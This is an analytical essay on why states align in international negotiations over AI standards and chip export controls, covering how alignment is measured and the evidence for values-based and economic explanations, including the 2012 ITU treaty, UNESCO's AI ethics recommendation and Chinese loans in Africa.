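# What drives alignment of states' positions in AI standards and export-control negotiations

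## How states negotiate AI standards and export controls, and how their agreement is measured

Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through common texts on how companies and public bodies should build, test and use AI systems, and over restrictions on exports of the advanced chips used to train the largest systems. Scholars of international relations call the closeness of two states' positions their alignment, and look for it in votes, signed texts and the rules that both states adopt. (AI researchers use the same word for the fit between a system's behaviour and human aims.) In both kinds of talks, states that coordinate their positions form a coalition, and a coalition that persists from issue to issue is a bloc.

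Observers disagree about why states fall into these groups. Some point to shared culture and political values, some to economic interest, and others to security. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the talks take place in very different forums, and the usual measures of agreement come from votes in just one of them, the United Nations General Assembly, where AI is a small and recent item on the agenda.

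### Standards, principles and controls

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to build, test or manage a product or process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Standards are voluntary, but if buyers ask for proof of compliance or a law refers to a standard, a firm that ignores it may lose customers or access to a market.

A principles document is a non-binding text in which governments state how people should develop or use AI. Such texts tend to be general, so a government can sign one without changing its domestic policy. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) compared documents from the UN, the G7, NATO and several other bodies and found that they all described AI as opening a new era, spreading inevitably, and bringing both risks and opportunities.

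Export controls cost firms more than technical standards or declarations of principles do, because firms must obtain a government licence before they send listed goods, software or know-how abroad, and they lose the sale if the licence is refused. Some controls are also extraterritorial, meaning they bind foreign firms outside the country that made them. Agreement between two states on a chip control is therefore much stronger evidence of a common position than agreement on a declaration of principles. Agreement on technical standards falls somewhere in between, since a new standard favours the firms that already work the way it prescribes.

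### The forums

Most international technical standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly publish their standards on information technology, including AI. The two accounted for about 85 percent of international product standards as of 2010, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Each country takes part through one national body, which has one vote. China's body belongs to the state, while the US body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is private. The national bodies send experts to the committees and working groups that draft the standards. Under ISO's rules, all full members may vote on a draft international standard, which can pass despite a minority's objections.

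Many of the experts work for companies. The United States Studies Centre points out that a multinational with offices in several countries can pay for experts on several national delegations at once, so a national vote at ISO is a less direct record of a government's view than a vote at the UN. Outsiders also cannot study those votes, because ISO and IEC do not publish them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes standards, mostly for telecommunications. Companies can join the technical work, but the ITU's member governments hold the votes, so ministries and regulators have more direct influence than they do at ISO.

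Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Its resolutions on AI are recommendations. The Assembly is useful to researchers because, when a vote is recorded, the UN publishes each state's choice.

Two groups of richer states have produced influential AI principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with 38 members, most of them wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019. The G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada, with the European Union taking part) has no charter and holds no formal votes. Its leaders and ministers issue joint statements. Both groups work by consensus among governments that were already similar before they negotiated, so their unanimity is weak evidence about why they agree.

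The broad multilateral forum for export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, which include Russia but not China, agree by consensus on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It dates from 1996 and succeeded the Cold War committee through which Western states kept strategic goods from the Warsaw Pact. The lists have no legal force of their own. Each member puts them into effect through its national controls (Nelson, 2022, *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*).

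Much can go wrong between those two steps. In 2013, members agreed to list software for penetrating computer networks, to keep it away from governments that would spy on their own citizens. The wording also covered tools that companies use to find and patch holes in their own systems. Private firms objected strongly, and the US government had to negotiate new language. The consensus rule is another obstacle because a single member can hold up a new entry. Supplier states that want to act anyway can agree on a plurilateral control, which a few of them apply outside the wider regime.

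### Three explanations and the data that stand for them

In the first account, governments with similar institutions and beliefs want similar rules. Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they usually use regime type as a proxy, meaning how democratic or autocratic a state is. In the economic account, governments back whatever serves their firms and protects their markets. The usual proxy is trade shares, such as the percentage of a country's exports that goes to China or the United States. In the security account, states side with the power that protects them and against the one they fear, and the obvious evidence is a list of alliance treaties.

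All of these proxies are rough, and alliance treaties may be the roughest. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) argues that they are an unclear and somewhat anachronistic measure of similar foreign policy, because states sign alliances for many reasons. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Geopolitical Alignments* (2026) separates alignment as agreement, seen in similar votes, from alignment as a relationship, seen in alliances or arms transfers. The two can give opposite results for the same state. Saudi Arabia looks aligned with China when alignment is defined by ideology, and with the United States when it is defined by security ties.

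The choice of measure affects the results. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan, 2026) used a language model to compile 373,020 events between 193 states and 24 major nations since 1960, from trade deals to wars, and to score each from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for extreme cooperation. When a country's relations with the major nations improved by one standard deviation and stayed better, its GDP per head was about 10 percent higher after 25 years. Similarity in UN voting showed little or no such link with growth. Governments can evidently vote alike at the UN without having close relations, and a study of AI diplomacy that measures friendship by UN votes will misjudge those cases.

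### Agreement rates and ideal points

The simplest measure of alignment is the agreement rate, the share of votes on which two states made the same choice. Suppose states A and B vote on four resolutions and differ on one. Their agreement rate is 3/4, or 0.75. The next year, the same four resolutions return and both states vote as before. But a conflict has flared up elsewhere, and its critics introduce two more resolutions on an issue over which A and B have always differed. The two states now agree on 3 of 6 votes, so their rate falls to 0.50 even though neither has changed its position.

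Researchers have refined the rate, but their changes don't solve this problem. Many count a yes against an abstention as half a disagreement, so if A had abstained on the one contested text while B voted yes, the first year's score would be 0.875. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, also argue for correcting the rate for chance agreement. Two states that each vote yes 90 percent of the time and no otherwise, independently of each other, will still agree on 82 percent of votes on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For such a pair, an observed rate of 0.85 looks like close alignment but is barely above what chance would produce.

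An agreement rate also cannot show which of two states moved. In early 2026 the Guardian published an analysis of UN votes that found countries voting less often with the United States and more often with China, and interpreted this as the world moving closer to China. Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026), by the keeper of the main database of UN positions, disputes that interpretation after checking how each state voted on the same resolution from one year to the next. In 2025 the United States switched its vote on 12 repeated resolutions, more than in any earlier year, compared with 4 in 2018 and 3 in 2019. 104 countries, including the main US allies, switched on none.

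That check is the basic idea behind the ideal point, a state's estimated position on a scale, inferred from its votes on many resolutions. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) places every UN member on a single line that reflects its attitude to the US-led liberal order. In outline, a state's leaning on a resolution equals b × x plus random noise, where x is the state's position on the line and b is how sharply the resolution divides one end of the line from the other. The state votes yes if its leaning is above an upper threshold, votes no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. Nobody observes x, b or the thresholds, so a statistical procedure searches for the values that best account for the votes cast.

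Repeated resolutions make estimates from different years comparable. When a text comes back almost unchanged, the model holds its b and thresholds fixed, so a change in a state's vote on it is attributed to a change in the state's position. In the example, A and B vote on the four returning texts as they did before, and their estimated positions stay roughly the same. The two extra resolutions have thresholds that fall between A and B. These votes may sharpen the estimate of the distance between the two states, but the model attributes the fall in agreement to the change in agenda.

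The distance between two states is the absolute difference between their ideal points, and researchers use these distances to group states into blocs. In *Fragmentation?* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues subtract a country's distance to the United States from its distance to China and divide by the sum of the two. A country at distance 1 from the United States and 3 from China scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, on a scale from −1 (identical to China) to 1 (identical to the United States). They assign the quarter of countries closest to each power to its bloc and call the rest nonaligned.

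The resulting blocs are unstable. When Airaudo and colleagues used positions from 2023 instead of 2021, 48 percent of countries changed bloc. When they kept 2021 but counted only votes on economic questions, 31 percent did. Dropping the Cold War years moved only 2 percent. Some of these changes come from the method, since a country can leave the top quarter because others overtook it. The measured trade gap between blocs also depends on which positions are used. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, trade between blocs was 11.8 percent below trade within them on the 2021 positions, 24.1 percent on the 2023 positions, and 9 percent on economic votes. A claim that "the Western bloc" voted together on AI therefore depends on the year and subject chosen to define the bloc.

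Ideal points also rest on strong assumptions. Häge and Hug object that the method needs a single line of conflict, a scale that keeps its meaning from year to year, and repeated texts that divide states in the same way each time. In tests of similar models on votes in the US Congress, these conditions were almost never met. Two of the method's inventors have since used two dimensions for UN votes, in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018). A single line between Washington and Beijing will describe states badly if poorer ones care most about access to AI while richer ones argue over its risks.

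### What the votes leave out

A more basic limit is that states often do not vote. Häge and Hug find that between 1945 and 2011, 50 to 90 percent of General Assembly resolutions passed without a roll call, depending on the year. The Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI for sustainable development also passed that way, so neither measure counts it. In the running example, counting six more texts that A and B both let pass without a vote would raise their agreement from 3 of 6 to 9 of 12, back to 0.75.

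Häge and Hug propose to count every consensus as a yes from all members. A government may have gone along under pressure or to avoid a public defeat. They reply that the same is true of a recorded yes, which is fair, although silence is surely an easier way to hide a reservation. Leaving out consensus decisions matters in practice. When Häge and Hug reran a well-known study of foreign aid with these decisions included and a correction for chance agreement, the link between a country's votes and the aid it received was no longer robust. Better data are now available. United Nations (2024) voting records cover only adopted resolutions that went to a recorded vote, whereas the *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* by Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby covers more than 22,000 decisions from 1946 to 2023, including decisions made without a vote.

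Most studies also discard absences. *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* (Coggins and Morse 2022) links nearly half of all absences to Article 19 of the UN Charter, which takes the vote from members that owe two years' dues. More than 50 countries, mostly weak ones, have lost their vote under this rule at some point since 1990. Other absences are tactical, as when a state misses one vote but is present for others on the same day. More than 20 members, including Israel, missed the March 2014 vote on Russia's annexation of Crimea, which passed by 100 to 11 with 58 abstentions. Israel's absence annoyed the United States and pleased Russia. Dropping it from an analysis removes one of the more revealing facts about Israel's position that year.

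Signed texts can overstate agreement, because governments sign many that require nothing of them. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two weeks after the United States had tightened its controls on chip sales to China. Even friendly governments sign agreements with little in them. The United States and the EU set up a mechanism to share information on standards, which critics cited by the United States Studies Centre describe as an agreement to exchange emails "when it is considered useful".

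A vote or signature, where there is one, doesn't show why a state agreed, and states can cast the same vote for different reasons. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026), a report from a Dutch institute of international relations, lists reasons governments might back Russia over Ukraine at the UN or avoid offending it: food security, trade with Russia, tactical considerations, or a wish for a world with several centres of power.

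### Why the causes are hard to separate

Suppose 30 rich democracies, all US allies that sell into the chip supply chain, vote for a text, and 30 autocracies with none of those traits vote against it. Regime type, alliances and supply-chain position would each predict all 60 votes, and no statistical method could separate their effects, because every state has either all of these traits or none. In the real world, these traits overlap almost as much. Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea, for example, are all wealthy democracies, US treaty allies and important suppliers to the chip industry.

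The causes also affect one another. Fan finds that countries that become democratic later develop closer relations with Western nations, so an apparent effect of democracy may partly work through diplomatic ties, and an apparent effect of those ties may partly reflect democracy. Governments also mix these motives. One sentence of the 2023 US standards strategy calls for standards that reflect American values and help American industry compete, and the United States Studies Centre finds that the EU and Australia also combine values and national interests in their strategies.

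The way alignment is measured can make its causes harder to separate. The ideal points of Bailey and colleagues correlate strongly with measures of liberalism, so explaining a state's vote on AI by its ideal point comes close to explaining it by the state's political values. Kusari, Roy and Sengupta (2026), in *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering*, group countries by their UN votes and GDP per head together. That may produce more sensible groups, but researchers can't use them to test whether income drives voting, because income helped determine the groups.

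The most informative cases are states for which the values, security and economic explanations predict different positions. Türkiye, a NATO member under increasingly autocratic rule, should keep its distance from Western positions on AI if values drive alignment and stay close to them if security does. India is a democracy without a US alliance, and a swing state courted by rival powers but committed to neither. Its values should pull it towards the Western texts, but it has no protector to please and so should be free to stay away. Allies with large sales to China are the best tests of the economic explanation. South Korea's memory-chip makers run big plants there, and the Dutch firm ASML sells Chinese customers the machines that print chips. The values and security explanations both predict that South Korea and the Netherlands will join American controls, while the economic explanation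 predicts that they will resist, delay or ask for exemptions.

Each of these cases is unusual in a different way. India buys Russian arms, and the Netherlands has influence in chip diplomacy because of a single company. The cases can show that an explanation fails somewhere, but there are too few of them to estimate how much each explanation matters in general.

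## The view that shared culture and political values drive alignment

Many AI rules settle political questions. A rule on facial recognition limits how closely the police may watch people in public, and a rule on chatbots may limit what people can learn from them about their own government. Proponents of this view argue that governments have already answered such questions in their constitutions and criminal codes, and that they side with states whose answers resemble theirs. A government can accept a text that fits its existing law with little difficulty, but it may have to change how it rules if the text contradicts that law.

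The novelty of AI adds to the argument, because few delegations can predict how a clause on it will affect their firms in ten years. In *Cyber Sovereignty*, a working paper on internet diplomacy, Hulvey (2022) argues that officials facing complex technical issues fall back on political principles they already understand, and that great powers compete to supply the principle. Hulvey calls this framing and cites signs of it in finance. Statist governments, which favour a strong state and reject outside interference, were among the first to hold China's currency in their reserves and were more likely to join the development bank that China set up as an alternative to the World Bank.

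The word "culture" covers several claims in this debate. Some people mean regime type, and argue that democracies side with one another because their institutions limit what rulers may do with a technology. Others mean beliefs about how far outsiders may judge or restrict what a state does at home, which is a question of sovereignty. Democracies can hold strong views on sovereignty too. Many members of the Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, are democracies, and Hulvey traces their attachment to sovereignty partly to their colonial past. Culture can also mean public attitudes, such as what ordinary people think of surveillance or of machines that kill, whatever their government's position. These claims need different evidence and sometimes predict different positions for the same state.

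### The 2012 telecommunications treaty

The most detailed evidence for this view predates the current AI boom. In December 2012, members of the ITU met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty last negotiated in 1988. Delegates expected to discuss matters such as roaming charges, but China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and several other authoritarian states pressed for governments to have a larger role in running the internet. Until then, private and non-profit bodies, many of them American, had largely run it. The United States replied that free expression and open markets depended on limiting the role of governments. The talks ended without consensus, and the main disagreement was over whether the treaty should cover the internet (Fidler, 2013).

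Hulvey counts 89 states that backed the revised treaty and 55 that did not, and uses logistic regression to find what distinguished them. This method estimates how each trait of a state changes the odds of a yes. If p is the probability that a state backed the treaty, the model is, in outline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (distance from the United States) + b₂ × (G77 membership) + controls

Distance here is the gap between two states' ideal points. A positive b₁ means states further from the United States were more likely to back the treaty. Hulvey also uses an expert index of liberal democracy from V-Dem, a research project that rates political institutions. Ten control variables represent other possible explanations, including trade dependence on China, defence agreements with the United States, internet access and the number of times a government had asked Google for user data.

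Greater distance from the United States predicted support for the treaty. Azerbaijan, at 3.10 on a scale that runs to 4.62, had an estimated 99 percent chance of backing it, assuming its other traits were average. For G77 members, the estimated chance was 97 percent. The estimate for Denmark, at 1.5, is harder to use because Hulvey gives it as both 0.5 percent and 5 percent, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 63 percent. The model distinguishes countries at the two ends of the scale but is imprecise near Denmark's position.

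Neither trade dependence on China nor defence ties with the United States made a detectable difference, but with only 144 states and more than ten variables, the model could easily have missed a modest effect. States with more Chinese digital projects tended to back the treaty. China launched the Belt and Road programme, which includes these projects, only in 2013, so some of them may have resulted from good relations rather than influenced the vote.

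*To Sign or Not to Sign* (Bader, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about the same treaty. Domestic institutions at odds with US liberalism, together with the unequal spread of communications technology, best explained which states adopted it. Trade and security ties had no visible influence, but US aid moved autocracies, though not democracies, towards the American position. The agreement between the two studies gives some support to the finding, but both rest on a single treaty. Both also find that poorly connected countries were more likely to support the treaty, which may reflect a wish for development as much as a political belief.

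Hulvey's count of 55 opponents appears to include every state that did not accept the treaty, whatever its reason. *Who rules the Internet?* (2012), a Los Angeles Times editorial published as the conference closed, reported that 88 delegations accepted the treaty, the United States and 20 others refused it, and 34 were undecided. The 21 that refused and the 34 undecided add up to 55.

Hulvey's second test has two parts. One divides states into thirds by their distance from the United States in UN votes and shows how each third responded to the treaty:

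| Third | Backed the treaty | Did not | Share backing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statist | 47 | 2 | 96% |
| Independent | 35 | 9 | 80% |
| Liberal | 7 | 42 | 14% |

The independent third, which includes Rwanda, Mozambique and Ethiopia, gave China its majority. Hulvey concludes that appeals to sovereignty attract many governments that are not firmly in either camp, while American appeals to individual freedom mostly attracted states that already agreed with them.

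The seven supporters in the liberal third were South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine, Panama, South Sudan, Papua New Guinea and Russia. Russia had campaigned alongside China for state control of the internet, so a measure based on UN votes on many subjects evidently misplaces some states on the question of who should govern a technology.

The other part of the test is the argument over the treaty's preamble. The United States wanted members to promise to apply the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. China objected that this gave states duties and no rights, and asked for a mention of rights such as sovereignty, development and access to networks. Sweden and Denmark answered that human rights belong to individuals. Togo's delegate asked what purpose the treaty served if it did not recognise the rights of states. The African Group then offered a compromise, and the chair called a vote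 on a sentence recognising member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. It passed by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The United States immediately announced that it would not sign. Its ambassador, in remarks reproduced in LIRNEasia's *who signed itrs and who did not* (2012), objected that the treaty was inconsistent with the model in which companies and civil society help govern the internet.

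Hulvey interprets the vote as a victory for sovereignty over liberalism, but some delegations had more practical reasons. Botswana's delegate argued that a state without access to networks could not offer its citizens online schooling or health care. A government could vote for the sentence on those grounds without sharing China's view of human rights. Every delegation had heard China's case, so the vote cannot show whether China changed anyone's mind or whether governments arrived with their views already formed.

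Hulvey's variables describe UN votes, institutions and coalition membership. They don't measure culture in the everyday sense, such as the cultural distance researchers can estimate from surveys that ask people in two countries the same questions about religion, family and authority. The 2012 treaty is therefore evidence about regime type and beliefs about sovereignty, but it doesn't show whether countries with similar customs vote alike.

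A coalition similar to the one in 2012 has since appeared in talks on AI. Global Partners Digital (2025), which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, reported that the G77 and China declined to support a draft in UN negotiations on AI governance. They wanted member states to lead, companies and campaigners to have little role, and developing countries to get more help writing their own AI laws.

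### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. All 193 members accepted it, so researchers can't tell from the adoption which states disagreed. The negotiating record is more useful because UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) often names the states that asked for a change, including those whose requests were rejected.

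Twenty-four independent experts from all regions wrote the first draft in 2020. About 300 people representing 102 member states, along with observers, then met online in April and June 2021. Between those sessions, delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. The chair asked them to raise only points of high importance to their countries, so the objections that remained are a fair guide to what governments cared about.

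Russia and Iran lost several of these arguments. Both wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights and to add a mention of domestic legislation to a paragraph on open data. Most other delegations refused, arguing that the text was non-binding and that further qualifications would weaken it. Both also recorded a concern that protection for whistle-blowers would mean nothing under their laws. Russia alone objected to the term "gender diversity" and reserved its position on how UNESCO would assess and monitor the use of AI.

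Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, studied states' written positions and recordings of the debates, and distinguished liberal from sovereignist preferences. He explains in later work on multilateralism that the distinction depended on the role a government wanted for states. Sovereignists wanted each state to keep exclusive authority over AI, with limited cooperation, while multilateralists wanted universal cooperation on common rules. Natorski places Russia and Iran in the sovereignist camp and mostly Western states in the other, but he also finds a wide range of positions that combined the two outlooks. Because his categories come from the delegates' own arguments, they describe the camps well but can't establish whether a government's beliefs or its interests put it in one.

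Other disputes did not follow this division. Britain and Singapore, whose political systems differ a good deal, both preferred the older wording on privacy in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects people from "arbitrary interference". Singapore also worried that a duty to share code or datasets could infringe intellectual property. Japan wanted to leave open whether an AI system could ever have legal personality. Russia, which defended sovereignty in most of these arguments, asked for an explicit mention of minority languages in AI education.

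Differences in cultural tradition caused less disagreement. The drafters based a paragraph on peaceful and just societies on Ubuntu, the African philosophy that people are people through their relations with others. UNESCO's account of that discussion mentions only a British request for the source. Delegates argued much harder over whether human rights should take precedence and whether national law should limit the text. On this evidence, beliefs about state authority divided governments more than differences in moral tradition did.

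### Whether publics differ

If shared public attitudes produced alignment, people in allied countries should hold similar views on AI and people in rival countries different ones. Most of the comparable polling concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and responses to one older poll do not divide countries by regime type. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a poll of 18,795 people, found more support in three democracies, India (50 percent), Israel (41 percent) and Brazil (36 percent), than in China (32 percent) or the United States (24 percent). Opposition was also higher in China (60 percent) than in the United States (52 percent), because fewer Chinese respondents were undecided.

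People in two countries may give the same answer to a poll for different reasons. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested those reasons in *Mind over Metal*, using a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied what respondents learned about the risk that an autonomous weapon would misidentify its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by Peace Research Center Prague, reports that information about risk affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

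The higher Chinese support fits the idea that values differ between rival powers. The similar response to risk fits it less well, because it suggests that people in quite different societies weigh the same danger in much the same way. Public opinion also reaches negotiating positions far less directly in China than in a country with competitive elections.

American opinion also depends on what rivals do. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but views shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). For respondents who changed their views, the moral objection depended on the security situation. States' positions on banning such weapons raise the same problem and bear more directly on the security explanation.

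### Whether values are a cover for interests

Critics of the view can accept that states talk about values and still deny that values drive their positions. In 2012 the United States defended a free internet while pointing to the growth of American firms such as Google and Cisco, and Google lobbied against the ITU. China defended sovereignty, but it also wanted to reduce American influence over the internet and protect Communist Party rule from online dissent. Hulvey describes both governments as choosing their arguments strategically. Critics can also cite UNESCO's text, which opposes mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). Yet the members that adopted it include states known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents, as Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out.

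Even if Washington and Beijing choose their arguments to suit themselves, an appeal to sovereignty wins votes only if other governments care about sovereignty. In the 2012 case, those governments' political outlook predicted their choices well, while their trade and defence ties predicted them poorly. Saudi Arabia backed the treaty despite depending heavily on American military help. Russia and Iran kept pressing for changes to a non-binding UNESCO text even after most delegations had rejected their proposals, which they had little reason to do if values were only a bargaining tool.

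*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps Chinese official, military and academic writing on the subject and finds that it replaces universal ethics with frameworks based on sovereignty. China's arguments about sovereignty are therefore not meant only for foreign delegations. However, Chinese scholars and officers write under political constraints, so their agreement is weaker evidence of sincere belief than it would be elsewhere.

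The reply does not fully separate values from interests. A ruler who censors the internet to stay in power has an interest in sovereignty and may also believe in it. Regime type would predict the ruler's vote either way, so someone forecasting coalitions does not need the distinction. It matters more to a negotiator, because a government that opposes a privacy rule as a threat to its hold on power will probably not give way for a trade concession, whereas one that uses the language of sovereignty only to get a better deal might.

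### What the view predicts for the exceptional cases

The different meanings of "culture" need to be separated because they predict different positions for India. Its regime type should bring it close to Western states on texts about individual rights, while its colonial history and G77 membership should bring it close to China on texts about who governs AI. If beliefs about sovereignty matter most, India will support common principles but resist any body that could judge its conduct.

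Türkiye backed the 2012 treaty. The view would now predict that choice because Türkiye's government is increasingly autocratic, but its UN votes at the time placed it among the liberal states. South Korea also backed the treaty, which is hard to explain by either values or security, since it is a democracy and an American ally.

If shared values decide which states join chip controls, democracies should also exempt one another from them, so American controls that restrict sales to other democracies would count against the view. A government's bargaining over exemptions for sales to China would also count against it, unless that government accepted the aim of the controls and disputed only their cost.

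Culture and regime type usually change slowly, so positions based on them should be stable. American voting at the UN changed suddenly in 2025, after a change of president but not of regime type. Supporters of the view can attribute this to the outlook of the government in office, but they must then expect coalitions on AI to shift with elections.

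## The view that economic interests drive alignment

A common technical standard can benefit every country that adopts it but help some far more than others. Proponents of the economic view argue that governments take sides mainly according to how a rule would affect their own firms and buyers. On this view, a democracy and an autocracy that make and import the same products should want the same standard, while two democracies whose firms sell competing products should disagree.

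### How a standard divides the gains

Suppose firms in countries A and B use different formats to send video from cameras to AI software. If both countries adopt one format, every camera works with every program, and each country gains 10 from the larger market. But if they choose A's format, B's firms must spend 4 redesigning their products and pay 2 in licence fees to the firms in A that own the patents. If they choose B's format, A's firms pay these amounts instead, and the licence fees go to firms in B.

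| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's format | 12 | 4 |
| Both use B's format | 4 | 12 |
| Each keeps its own | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists call this structure a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Both countries prefer either common format to none, so they have reason to negotiate, but each wants the other to adapt. The talks fail if adapting costs too much. If redesign cost B 9 instead of 4, B would lose 1 by adopting A's format, so it would keep its own.

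Market size also matters. *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo 2021) points out that complying with a different standard can raise a firm's production costs but may give it access to more customers. On this view, a government would therefore give way more readily to a power that buys a lot from its firms.

Country C makes neither cameras nor software and will pay licence fees whichever format wins, so its interest depends on what it has already bought. If its police and phone companies run A's equipment, B's format would force them to replace it or pay for converters, so C supports A. That gives A's government a reason to help its firms sell abroad early, even at a low price, because each sale adds a potential supporter.

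Some proposals at the ITU closely matched products already on sale. In 2019, leaked documents showed that Chinese firms, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, had proposed standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. According to Tripathi's (2025) master's thesis, *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, one proposal from ZTE and China Mobile described street lamps with built-in cameras and resembled the two companies' own products. Many developing countries look to ITU standards when deciding what to install, so approval would probably have helped sales. Tripathi thinks China also wanted to make such surveillance seem normal. Commercial and political motives would have led to the same proposals, so this case doesn't show how much each mattered.

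Governments can also win support by lending. A loan often pays for the lender's equipment, which gives the borrower a stake in the lender's standards even if the lender never asks for its vote. Lenders can apply pressure as well. Lang and Steinert (2025), in *The Illiberal Challenge to the Liberal International Order*, distinguish coercion, where a state gives way because it would otherwise lose money, from competition, where it changes its position to win more. Trade can have a similar effect if a government fears that its exporters will lose access to a market because of how it votes.

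### Chinese loans and African support for Huawei's proposal

Tugendhat and Voo tested the lending mechanism on a case close to AI standards. Between September 2019 and May 2020, Huawei and other Chinese companies, universities and a ministry proposed that the ITU study New IP, a new set of rules for moving data across networks. They argued that existing internet protocols would not suit uses such as driverless cars and remote surgery. The United States, Britain and other Western European countries opposed the work. Critics said that the design was untested and that internet protocols were the job of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a non-governmental body. In July 2020, ten African countries submitted a statement supporting the Chinese proposal.

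Tugendhat and Voo compared the signatories with a list of 90 Chinese loans, made between 2000 and 2019, for African digital infrastructure projects that were complete or under way. Eight of the ten signatories had borrowed, but more borrowers stayed silent than signed. Ethiopia, the largest borrower at just over $3.5 billion, was among those that stayed silent. Tugendhat and Voo concluded that the loans had very little connection to the signatories' support.

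The paper's data leave more room for a connection between borrowing and signing than that conclusion suggests, because the share of borrowers that signed matters more than the number that stayed silent. The paper names 32 African borrowers, not counting Côte d'Ivoire. Eight of them (25%) signed, compared with two of the other 22 countries, one of which was Côte d'Ivoire. The gap may be chance. If ten countries had signed at random, eight or more of them would have been borrowers about one time in eight. However, the paper's text says Côte d'Ivoire had no such loans, while its charts show some. If the charts are right, nine of the ten signatories had borrowed, and nine or more would have done so by chance only about one time in 26.

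The timing of China's loans also counts against vote-buying. China lent about $8.9 billion for these projects between 2000 and 2014 but only $1.7 billion between 2015 and 2018, so most of the money went out long before Huawei needed support. Tugendhat and Voo think it more likely that the proposal appealed to many African governments regardless of the loans, because it hinted at greater state control over networks. They note that Nigeria, a signatory, banned Twitter the following year. That would support the values explanation, although the signatories gave economic reasons in their statement, including remote health care, farming and mining.

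Signatures are an imperfect measure of support for the proposal, because governments gave up nothing by signing and others may have backed it quietly. The loans are also a poor measure of which equipment a country uses, because large phone companies such as MTN and Vodacom can buy from Huawei without Chinese credit. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether importers favour the standards of their existing suppliers.

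### Belt and Road membership and UN votes

The Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, began in 2013 and allows a wider test because so many states have joined. Weyrauch and Steinert's *The Belt and Road Initiative and its Impact on Voting* uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in members' voting with the change in non-members'. If members agreed with China on 80 percent of UN votes before joining and 85 percent afterwards, while non-members went from 70 to 74 percent, the method would attribute one percentage point of the members' five-point rise to membership. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme. The study also controls for similarities in institutions and economies.

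*Blame It on China?* (2025) used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before an event and looks for a break when the event occurs. In outline, the model is:

voting closeness in year t = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − 2013) + noise

D is 0 before 2013 and 1 from 2013 on, so c measures any sudden jump and d measures any change in the trend. Using General Assembly votes from 1980 to 2024, the study found a move towards China in 2013 that soon faded. Non-participants moved further away. Participants stayed closer to China than non-participants, but they did not move towards it.

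A jump in 2013 is hard to attribute to membership because many states joined years later. Xi Jinping also became China's president that year, and the method can't separate two changes that happened together. The lack of a lasting effect is more informative, and other work agrees with it. Lang and Steinert's *Belt and road initiative membership and voting patterns in the United Nations* uses the record of members compiled by Steinert and Weyrauch (2024) and finds no link between membership and voting with China in the UN Human Rights Council. Jungdahl (2021), of the US National Intelligence University, found that China's relative influence appeared to be falling, judging by UN votes and foreign opinion polls.

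Even if members of the Belt and Road Initiative did vote more like China, membership might not be the reason. *Two Paths*, a study of why states join, notes that the memorandum they sign creates few or no obligations. It found that democracies and states with close security ties to the United States were less likely to sign. Those traits probably also keep a state's votes away from China's, so politics that predate the programme could explain both joining and voting alike. *Reassessing the Impact of China's Belt and Road Initiative* (Wong and Downes, 2024) similarly argues that the programme may be a product of countries' economic links with China instead of their cause.

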